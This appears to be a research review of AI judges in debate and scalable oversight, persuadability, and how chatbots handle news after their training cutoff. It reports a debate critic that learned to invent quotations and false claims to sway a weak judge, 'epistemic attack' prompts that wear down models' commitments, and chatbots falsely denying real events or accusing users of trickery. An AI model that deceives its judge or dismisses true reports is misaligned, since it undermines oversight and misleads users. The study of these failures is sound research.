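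Only the false side was argued forcefully, so these results don't show that forcefulness persuades models more than truth does. A fair test would also have paired forceful true arguments with plain false ones. The test also had no condition without arguments, so a judge that would have chosen the myth about sharks anyway counts as persuaded. The models' training data probably included many of these myths, along with the corrections.

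A forceful style may not matter much. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Compared with wrong answers that had no explanation, the judges rejected those with a plain explanation 12.7 percentage points less often, and those with an explanation written to persuade 12.5 points less often.

Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when the added text gave the answer no support. The open models lost about 20 points on average. Two recent proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

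### Debates about little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues matched the two sides more closely. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Unlike the debaters in the story experiments, neither copy had a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

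Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Other people questioned a single consultant instead, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence rose.

Because accuracy started at 41.3%, which is below chance, it could have risen through guessing alone. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. If they had all replaced their first answer with a coin toss, about 46 would have been right, and 53 or more would have been right about one time in eleven. A larger group provides better evidence that debate can lift people above chance. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after they read a debate and before they discussed it with others, though the rise was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

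People also had some sense of when they were right. Across both groups, 61% of the answers after a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of the answers were given with confidence that high.

The model judges started from a very different position:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
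| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 (p = .044) and Gemma (p < .01) were statistically significant. Claude's fall was not (p = .068), though it did significantly worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. The first five models already knew most of the answers, so their results are weak evidence about judges that do not know the subject. GPT-5.2 may have improved only because the debate helped it retrieve what it had learned in training.

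The results for the weaker judges, three small open models, are more informative. Accuracy fell for all three, but significantly only for Gemma, which dropped from 72% to about chance. One explanation is that Gemma gave little weight to its initial belief, as the models in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests did, and the two opposing arguments then influenced it about equally. It may also have chosen by position. The researchers ran every debate in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first speaker would score 50%.

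### Judges with a false belief

Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give some model judges a general belief about each technology, which was true for half the judges and false for the other half. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time, and debate reduced this to 8.1%. With the true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate therefore strengthened the belief's effect on this judge. A single consultant weakened that effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one.

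Debate affected other models differently. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. So a model's accuracy without a false belief doesn't show how well it can correct itself when it has one.

A judge with a false belief is worse off than an ignorant one because its prior favours the wrong answer. It is also unclear how far these judges believed the views they were assigned. They were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that stuck to the false statement may only have been playing its role while its stored knowledge favoured the true one.

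### When a correct minority gives way

If one judge is unreliable, several might correct each other. Carro and colleagues had panels of three or seven model judges read a debate and then discuss it for three rounds. The majority held the true belief in some panels and the false one in others.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate and then discussed their answers. During the discussion, outvoted judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

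Correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones in these uniform panels, but less often in panels that combined different models and personas:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
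| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues' results are too weak to show that falsehood persuades identical judges more than truth does. The difference was not significant when they allowed for how confident the judges were (p = .22). They also point out that the false beliefs may have taken hold more firmly than the true ones, even though they used the same method for both. The evidence that judges conform to a majority is much stronger.

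In panels of seven, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but lowered that of uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so either could explain the gain. Human judges were most accurate when their votes were weighted by confidence, without discussion (45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it).

### What a critic has to add

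The mixed results are consistent with an older study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), in which Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic. According to Carro and colleagues, debate on these tasks offered little benefit over asking the judge directly when no text was hidden from the judge. It could also lower accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters or much weaker than them.

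*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation of when debate works. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a model solve a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and then had a critic say whether it agreed with the solution and why. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend a position it rejected. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions that the solver defended without a critic.

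The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that were right with the share of correct solutions it approved. A judge that approves everything scores badly, even when most solutions are correct, because it identifies none of the incorrect ones.

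| Solver and critic | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are not significant, and the third was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge checked far less after the critic responded, reporting its disagreement as testimony. Because the two conditions were either both present or both absent in every pairing, these results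 can't show which one matters more.

Most of the gain came from judges approving wrong solutions less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Leaving out the replies between solver and critic made no measurable difference, and the same was true in Arnesen and colleagues' story debates.

The first row of the table is the best evidence here that arguments can help a judge with problems beyond its ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight. But a critic can point to a square that breaks the pattern in a puzzle, or an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then check the objection. The same check exposes false objections and so makes them less persuasive, but a judge can't check a claim about a stranger's date of birth this way.

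A judge may fail to check an answer even when the problem allows it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the mathematics problems itself. The critic learned to invent quotations or falsely claim that the other debater had misread the question, instead of criticising the mathematics, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply helped more with this judge than with the normal one, which the researchers call tentative evidence that extra turns are useful.

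### Truth's advantage among people

The clearest comparison of *t* and *f* comes from experiments on people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used 30 hard questions, mostly about physics and probability, with two possible answers each. In the first experiment, participants initially answered 49% correctly, about what guessing would give. They then chatted for up to five minutes with a model that argued for an assigned answer, true or false.

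In 677 of these conversations, across four experiments, the model argued against the person's own answer, and the person could not tell from its track record whether it was right. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. By the formula above, if everyone starts out disagreeing with such an advocate, they end up right only 55% of the time.

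The advantage depended on how sure people had been. The first two columns of figures below are the researchers' estimates, and the last follows from the formula:

| Confidence before the conversation | Won over to the true answer | Won over to the false answer | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 58.5% |

Arguments for true and false answers persuaded unsure people equally well. Arguments for the truth did better with confident people, almost entirely because those who were already right were harder to talk out of their answer. The advantage therefore came mostly from what listeners already knew, rather than from more convincing arguments.

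This analysis was exploratory, and results varied between experiments. In the first, which ended with the question each person was least sure of, models won 76% of the conversations when arguing for the truth and 82% when arguing for a falsehood. In the fourth, where people started out confident, human advocates won 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63%, a difference that just missed significance (p = .06).

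Some falsehoods were difficult to defend, as Irving and colleagues would expect. One question was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models that had to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of those conversations, since doubling the size once shows the error. Overall, models abandoned their position in 8% of conversations when it was false and in only one of 1,467 when it was true. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the questions that accounted for most of the cases where models gave up. But it also seems to follow instructions better than the older GPT-4.5, which could make it better at defending false answers.

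People were also poor at working out an assistant's track record from its arguments alone. When nobody told them the right answers, an assistant that had been wrong on the previous four questions persuaded 89% of them on the next one, and an assistant that had been right every time persuaded 90%. When they were told the answers, the figures were 61% and 95%. A track record, the kind of evidence Goldman rates best, is therefore of little use unless someone supplies the answers.

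All of this concerns people. Wu and colleagues found that models, like people, follow a document less readily when they are surer of their own answer. Whether false arguments also persuade an unsure model judge as well as true ones needs a separate test.

### How much the advocate matters in court

A judge can be too easily persuaded even when a dispute has no agreed right answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissent among the original judges. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 other models or model versions acted as judges. The judging models had general legal knowledge and a summary of the facts.

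Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so if only the merits of a case counted, each would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from this as

$$\text{persuadability} = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the result is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. In each judge's most uneven pairing, the figure ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, which means that the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. On average across all pairings, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were less affected than most of the small or open models.

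A stronger advocate might win by raising a point that the other missed, which should influence a judge, or by presenting the same points better. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had lost because they overlooked good points, the summary should have helped them, but the gaps between stronger and weaker advocates changed little. Presentation therefore probably accounts for part of the stronger advocates' advantage.

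A low score isn't always a good sign, because a judge that picks at random, or always favours the first argument, would score zero. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, and it may have been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

The experiment can't show whether better advocacy leads to better decisions. But if a case has one right outcome and the verdict changes with the advocates, at least one verdict is wrong.

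### Arguments that apply to any answer

An argument can also sway a model without being about the answer. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) uses the term *epistemic attack* for a prompt that challenges whether the model can know anything, hold values or have a lasting identity. One such prompt uses a theory of consciousness to argue that a commitment to avoiding harm is only a story told after the fact, then asks whether this changes the model's position.

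General doubt about knowledge applies equally to true and false answers, so it should not change which of two dates of birth a judge chooses, though it might reasonably make the judge more cautious about everything.

Au and Noronha put 90 such challenges to seven models, one of them at two levels of reasoning. Nemotron 3 Super gave way at least partly on 23% of the challenges, the lowest share, and Ministral 8B on 87%, the highest. Complete reversals were much rarer, at 1% to 12%. DeepSeek V3.1 gave way 77% of the time when the challenge attacked the authority of its reasoning, but only 30% to 39% for the other three types. One of the more effective remedies was telling models that philosophical claims about truth do not by themselves justify revising a factual answer.

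Only 20 of the 90 items were factual. The rest concerned matters such as ethics and the model's description of itself, where a partial concession may be sensible. Deciding what counted as giving way was also hard. Two people who labelled the same 30 responses agreed on 70% of them.

### Training a model to change its mind for the better

A model that never changed its answer would resist every false argument but also ignore every correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to resist false arguments and accept corrections. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it was right and if it led to right answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of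 examples in which the better reply resisted the other speaker's argument and examples in which it accepted it.

The table shows how this training affected Llama 3.1 70B, compared with training on only one kind of example. The first column of figures shows how often the model adopted false information that another speaker argued for. The other two show its accuracy on trivia before and after a user said "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

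| Training | False information adopted | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training only to resist protected the model slightly better from false information, but the model's average accuracy was poor even before the challenge and varied widely between training runs. On a test in which the other speaker was right half the time, three models averaged 63.9% with training on both kinds of example and 48.9% without it. A model that always kept its answer, or always switched, would have scored 50%.

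The training also improved accuracy when models discussed questions with each other. When an untrained 70B model was paired with an 8B model, accuracy was 8.7 points lower with one of them going first than with the other. After training, the order hardly mattered, and average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a trained model switched answers when it gave the proposed answer a high probability and its current answer a low one. How confident the replies sounded had little effect. This rule works well for trivia, because the 70B model could already answer nearly three quarters of the questions correctly. For Sarah Kim's two dates of birth, the probabilities are about equal before anyone argues, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer either date.

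## Claims about events after the training data ends

A model cannot have learned who won an election held after its training data ends, but it may still have an answer, because the data covers who held the office before. A model judging answers about recent events can therefore have outdated knowledge as well as gaps. It can reject a true report because the report contradicts what used to be true, or accept a false one because nothing it has learned contradicts it.

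Suppose a country's head of government has a 20% chance of leaving office in any year. A model that can correctly name the officeholder at its knowledge cutoff should assign a 93% probability to that person still being in office four months later, but only 74% after 16 months. To get this right, the model needs both its cutoff date and today's date, and it often estimates both poorly.

### Why the stated cutoff is unreliable

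Most developers publish a single cutoff date for each model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' knowledge extends to that date. They collected monthly copies of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted the wording of each copy. They call the month whose copies a model predicts best its *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

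Three groups of models trained on a collection called the Pile had an effective cutoff of about March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

One cause is that developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a series of copies of large parts of the web. A copy made in 2023 still contains many pages with text from as early as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. The other cause is that developers' programs for removing repeated text miss pages that differ by a few characters, so an old version may appear many times and the newest only once. The Pile's developers deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and these copies outweighed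 the older versions. A model trained on the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

The problem depends on the kind of text. For New York Times articles, which don't have monthly versions as Wikipedia does, the older models that Cheng and colleagues tested had the expected cutoff. A model may therefore have learned the news of a given month but an older version of a tax rule or population figure. It may also have learned little about the last months before the cutoff.

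A model can also know things from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the date may cover only the main training text, while user feedback that developers collect later can add newer facts. They asked a version of GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) giving the cutoff as November 2023, and the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November.

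The meeting became official only on 8 November, so the model seems to have had information from after its stated cutoff. But Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a guess, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October. Either way, the model went from denying the meeting to giving a date because of one sentence about the cutoff. A model that denies an event may have learned to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date, regardless of what it has stored.

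Paleka and colleagues recommend the release date to anyone who needs a firm limit on a model's knowledge, because most developers do not change a version after releasing it. Even this limit fails if the developer later adds facts to the system prompt.

### What year a model takes it to be

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for a model's idea of the date in its grammar. They gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded which verb it expected next. A model should expect "was" after 1960 and "will" after 2040. The year implied by its verbs is the first one for which present and future forms are together more probable than past forms.

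Across 13 models that had not been trained as assistants, the year implied by a model's verbs was on average ten months away from the end of its training data. For Cheng and colleagues' method on the same models, the average difference was 2.7 years. But the two methods measure different things, so both results can be accurate for the same model. For example, RedPajama's verbs imply that it is 2021, while its version of Wikipedia is from 2019.

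Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked models directly for the current year, using ten prompts. Before assistant training, a small model, OLMo2-1B, gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts. After the first stage of that training, it answered 2023 to all ten. To find out why, they repeated this stage with every year in the training examples shifted by a fixed amount. When they shifted the years forward by 200, the model answered 2223.

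A model therefore learns which verb tenses go with which years from the main body of training text, and later learns to state the current year from the much smaller set of examples that makes it an assistant. The two abilities also depend on different processes inside the model. The researchers could change the tense the model expected by replacing a small part of its internal activity at the year itself. When they asked the model directly for the current year, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question.

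The usual way to tell a model the date is to put it in the system prompt. The researchers did this for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such prompts stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verbs matched only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year, and its verbs followed the prompt more often than those of any other model tested, but still only just over half the time. Editing the model's parameters could change either the year it stated or the year its verbs implied, but not both at once.

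Most of these target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while a chatbot normally has to handle a gap of only a year or two. The verbs a model uses may also have little effect on whether it accepts a news report as true. Still, the result suggests that a model can repeat the date in its prompt without changing its assumptions about what has already happened.

### Denying events that happened

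A model often has good reason to deny an event it has no memory of. If a foreign army had captured a president in 2010, thousands of pages in the training data would mention it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the data would contain no trace of such an event. Finding no trace then divides the odds that it happened by 1,000. If the event would have happened after the training cutoff, the data would contain no trace of it either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the lack of a trace is not evidence against it. A model that still treats it as evidence will confidently deny true reports.

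ChatGPT seems to have made this mistake on 3 January 2026, when United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reports that the magazine Wired asked several chatbots that morning, including the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, why the United States had done it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The search service Perplexity also denied it, while Claude and Gemini got it right, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

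The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, so Wired considered the denial expected behaviour. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they conclude that the program should have searched the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a similar explanation, saying that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it.

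The explanation is plausible but rests on very few answers, and by 5 January there was also far more news to find. A missing search explains only why the chatbots lacked the fact. ChatGPT could have replied, without searching, that its information ended in 2024. Perplexity had no evidence when it told the user that such claims "likely originate from misinformation".

Two months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 had denied that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that this happened when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Its training data went only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, its replies accused him of trickery and acknowledged the date only after it could look up current information.

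Even with search results, a model may still treat events after its training data ends as fictional. *Gemini's hypothetical present* (2026) is a user's account of Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning on questions about the news. When asked who led the Department of War, the model found pages from 2026 that mentioned a second Trump term and treated them as "alternate reality or satire", though its final answer was correct. Another prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model treated this as a further sign that somebody was testing it with an invented scenario.

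The same user says that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the main harm was wasted computation. One reader suggested that the suspicion might be a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation through documents, but nobody has tested this. If that is the cause, developers face a difficult choice, because a model whose training data ended a year ago may be unable to distinguish a strange but true report from an attempt at deception.

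The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that many of the answers were reliable but that the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September 2026, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. The article also reports that Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

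Several models also changed their answer from day to day when asked what year England had last won a major football trophy. On some days they answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, and on others 2022. Stored knowledge alone can't easily explain these changes, since developers don't normally retrain a model overnight. The models may have searched on some days and relied on memory on others, or the answers may have varied by chance.

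Tech.co's *Study* describes an earlier BBC test in which ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister and Copilot named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister after both had left office.

### Repeating false claims about recent events

A language model can often reject a false claim about an event from the period its training data covers, because the claim conflicts with something the model has learned. If the event came later, the model can judge the claim only by how plausible it is, and people who invent news usually make it plausible.

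In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on ten false claims. It gave each chatbot 30 prompts, wording each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated false information in 10% of cases, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. A year earlier, Perplexity had refuted every false claim.

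Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false* reports that NewsGuard attributed the overall decline to chatbots no longer refusing to answer when they lacked information, and to subjects on which only propagandists had published anything. In one case, an imitation of a Romanian news channel used AI-generated audio of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, to claim that he had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several of them cited sites from a Russian propaganda network.

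A single prompt changes a chatbot's score by more than three points, so small differences between chatbots mean little. The rates also include requests designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, which ordinary users seldom make.

The results of a newer test were better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. On average, chatbots refuted the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot corrected the error. The chatbots did better than ordinary search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions and prompts differ from those in the 2025 test, so the two tests don't show how much chatbots have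 improved.

Both tests used only false stories, so their results cannot separate good judgement from general disbelief. Gemini correctly told NPR that the monastery story came from a Russian disinformation campaign, but Perplexity had wrongly given much the same kind of explanation for the reports about Maduro. A chatbot that called every surprising report disinformation would get a perfect score on NewsGuard's test but answer Wired's question incorrectly.

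Full Fact (2026) also asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including wars, AI-generated images and quarrels in the royal family. Models gave false information both before and after the charity published articles about the claims. Before publication, a search might have found little except the false claim. The later errors are more revealing because a correction was available by then, and the models either didn't find it or didn't give it enough weight.

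### Testing both errors at once

A fair test would include true and false claims from before and after a model's training cutoff, matched for how surprising they are, and would allow "cannot tell" as an answer. Without search, a reliable model should choose that answer much more often for the later claims. The drop in accuracy from the earlier claims to the later ones would show how much of the model's accuracy came from stored knowledge. A second run with search would show how much of that drop search could recover.

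Fact-checkers' archives contain true and false claims with known dates. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that gave 15 models over 6,000 claims from 18 years of work by the American site PolitiFact. Each model had to predict which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the site's fact-checkers had chosen. The models struggled, but carefully selected evidence helped. A claim from 2012 tests memory as well as judgement, because the training data may contain the fact-checkers' verdict.

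Restricting such a test to recent claims creates other problems, and Paleka and colleagues found several of them in tests of forecasting. Researchers often write their questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. In one such collection, simple programs used shortcuts like this to answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The date of the test can also give away an answer. If someone in 2025 marks a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have reached that age.

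Researchers who let a model search but want to hide later events from it can't rely on search engines' date filters. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo and excluded everything after September 2024, they got a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

### What developers add to the prompt

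Developers can't retrain a model every day, so they supply the missing information in other ways. The simplest is to state the current date, as Meta does in the system prompt of its Llama 3 models. A model can use the date to work out how old its training data is, but it still has to infer that a country may have a new prime minister. In the Gemini example, the model instead treated the date as part of a test.

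Developers also add individual facts to the system prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Claude, whose cutoff was then November 2024, included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. This works for a few facts that many users will ask about, but not for a local election or a change to benefit rules.

Developers rely on web search to cover events after a model's training data ends. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", and Anthropic says its search tool gives Claude access to content from after its cutoff. Searching every time would be slow and expensive, so a program or the model itself decides when to search. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that the companies don't disclose how this works.

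Deciding when to search is hard because a model must first detect that its answer may be out of date. A question about today's weather obviously needs a search, but "Who is the prime minister?" looks answerable from memory, and models are most confident about the office-holders who appear most often in their training data. It would help if models searched for anything that can change, however well they remember it. Full Fact similarly asks developers to have models check live, authoritative sources for facts that depend on the date.

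### An election result from after the cutoff

*Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026) describes a blogger telling a chatbot that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York. The chatbot flatly denied it. When the blogger returned to the subject on 22 May 2026, the chatbot admitted that it had been too categorical. This is only an anecdote, but the same situation arises whenever a user mentions an election held after a model's training data ends.

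Suppose a model's training data ends in June, when polls gave the challenger in a mayoral election a 20% chance of winning in November. The following January, a user writes that the challenger won. Assume a user is 19 times as likely to write this if it is true as if it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, so the odds that the challenger won are now 0.25 × 19 = 4.75, or a probability of 83%.

A model that answers from memory will name the incumbent, treating the situation in June as current, and will be wrong 83% of the time. If it defers to the user, it will be right 83% of the time, but it would have accepted the opposite claim just as readily. Without search, it would do better to say that its information ends before the election and that the user's report is probably right, though it cannot confirm it. It can then answer the rest of the question on the assumption that the challenger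 won.

If the model searches, it can also find out that the user is wrong. Suppose the election office's website is 100 times as likely to name the challenger as the winner if she won as if she lost. If it names her, the odds that she won rise to 475 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. If it names the incumbent and is equally reliable, the odds that she won fall to 0.0475 to 1, a probability of about 4.5%.

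| Answer | If the challenger won | If the incumbent won |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | wrong | right |
| Deferring to the user | right | wrong |
| After a successful search | right | right |

Deferring looks good in this example because the election was certain to happen and the challenger had a real chance. If the user had reported that the mayor resigned last week, the prior probability might be 1% or less. Even if the user's word again multiplied the odds by 19, the probability would rise to at most about 16%. A model without search should therefore accept the result of a scheduled event more readily than news of an unscheduled one, but it has no grounds to flatly deny either.

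### Judging what a search finds

When a model lacks a fact about a recent event, it can search for pages that report it. Searching helps most when the event is important, several reliable organisations have reported it, and their reports agree. The model then only needs to read the reports and rely on them over its own memory.

False evidence can circulate about a real event. *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* (Dirga, 2026) explains that many of the pictures presented as showing his arrest were AI-generated or manipulated. A judge has to assess the capture and the pictures separately. Otherwise it might reject the capture because a picture is fake, or accept a fake picture because the capture was real.

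A model can also misuse correct figures. TRT Haber reports that one of Full Fact's daily questions asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini took the total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316 to get 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August, which is outside the period. Checking the dates would have revealed this error without any prior knowledge of migration.

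If a working search finds no reports of an event, the model can treat their absence as evidence that the event didn't happen. If an army had captured a president, newspapers all over the world would report it within hours, so finding no reports a day later is strong evidence that it didn't happen. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a remark by the speaker of a small country's parliament, because few journalists would report it. Few would publish a denial of an invented remark either, so the first pages a model finds may be the ones its inventors published.
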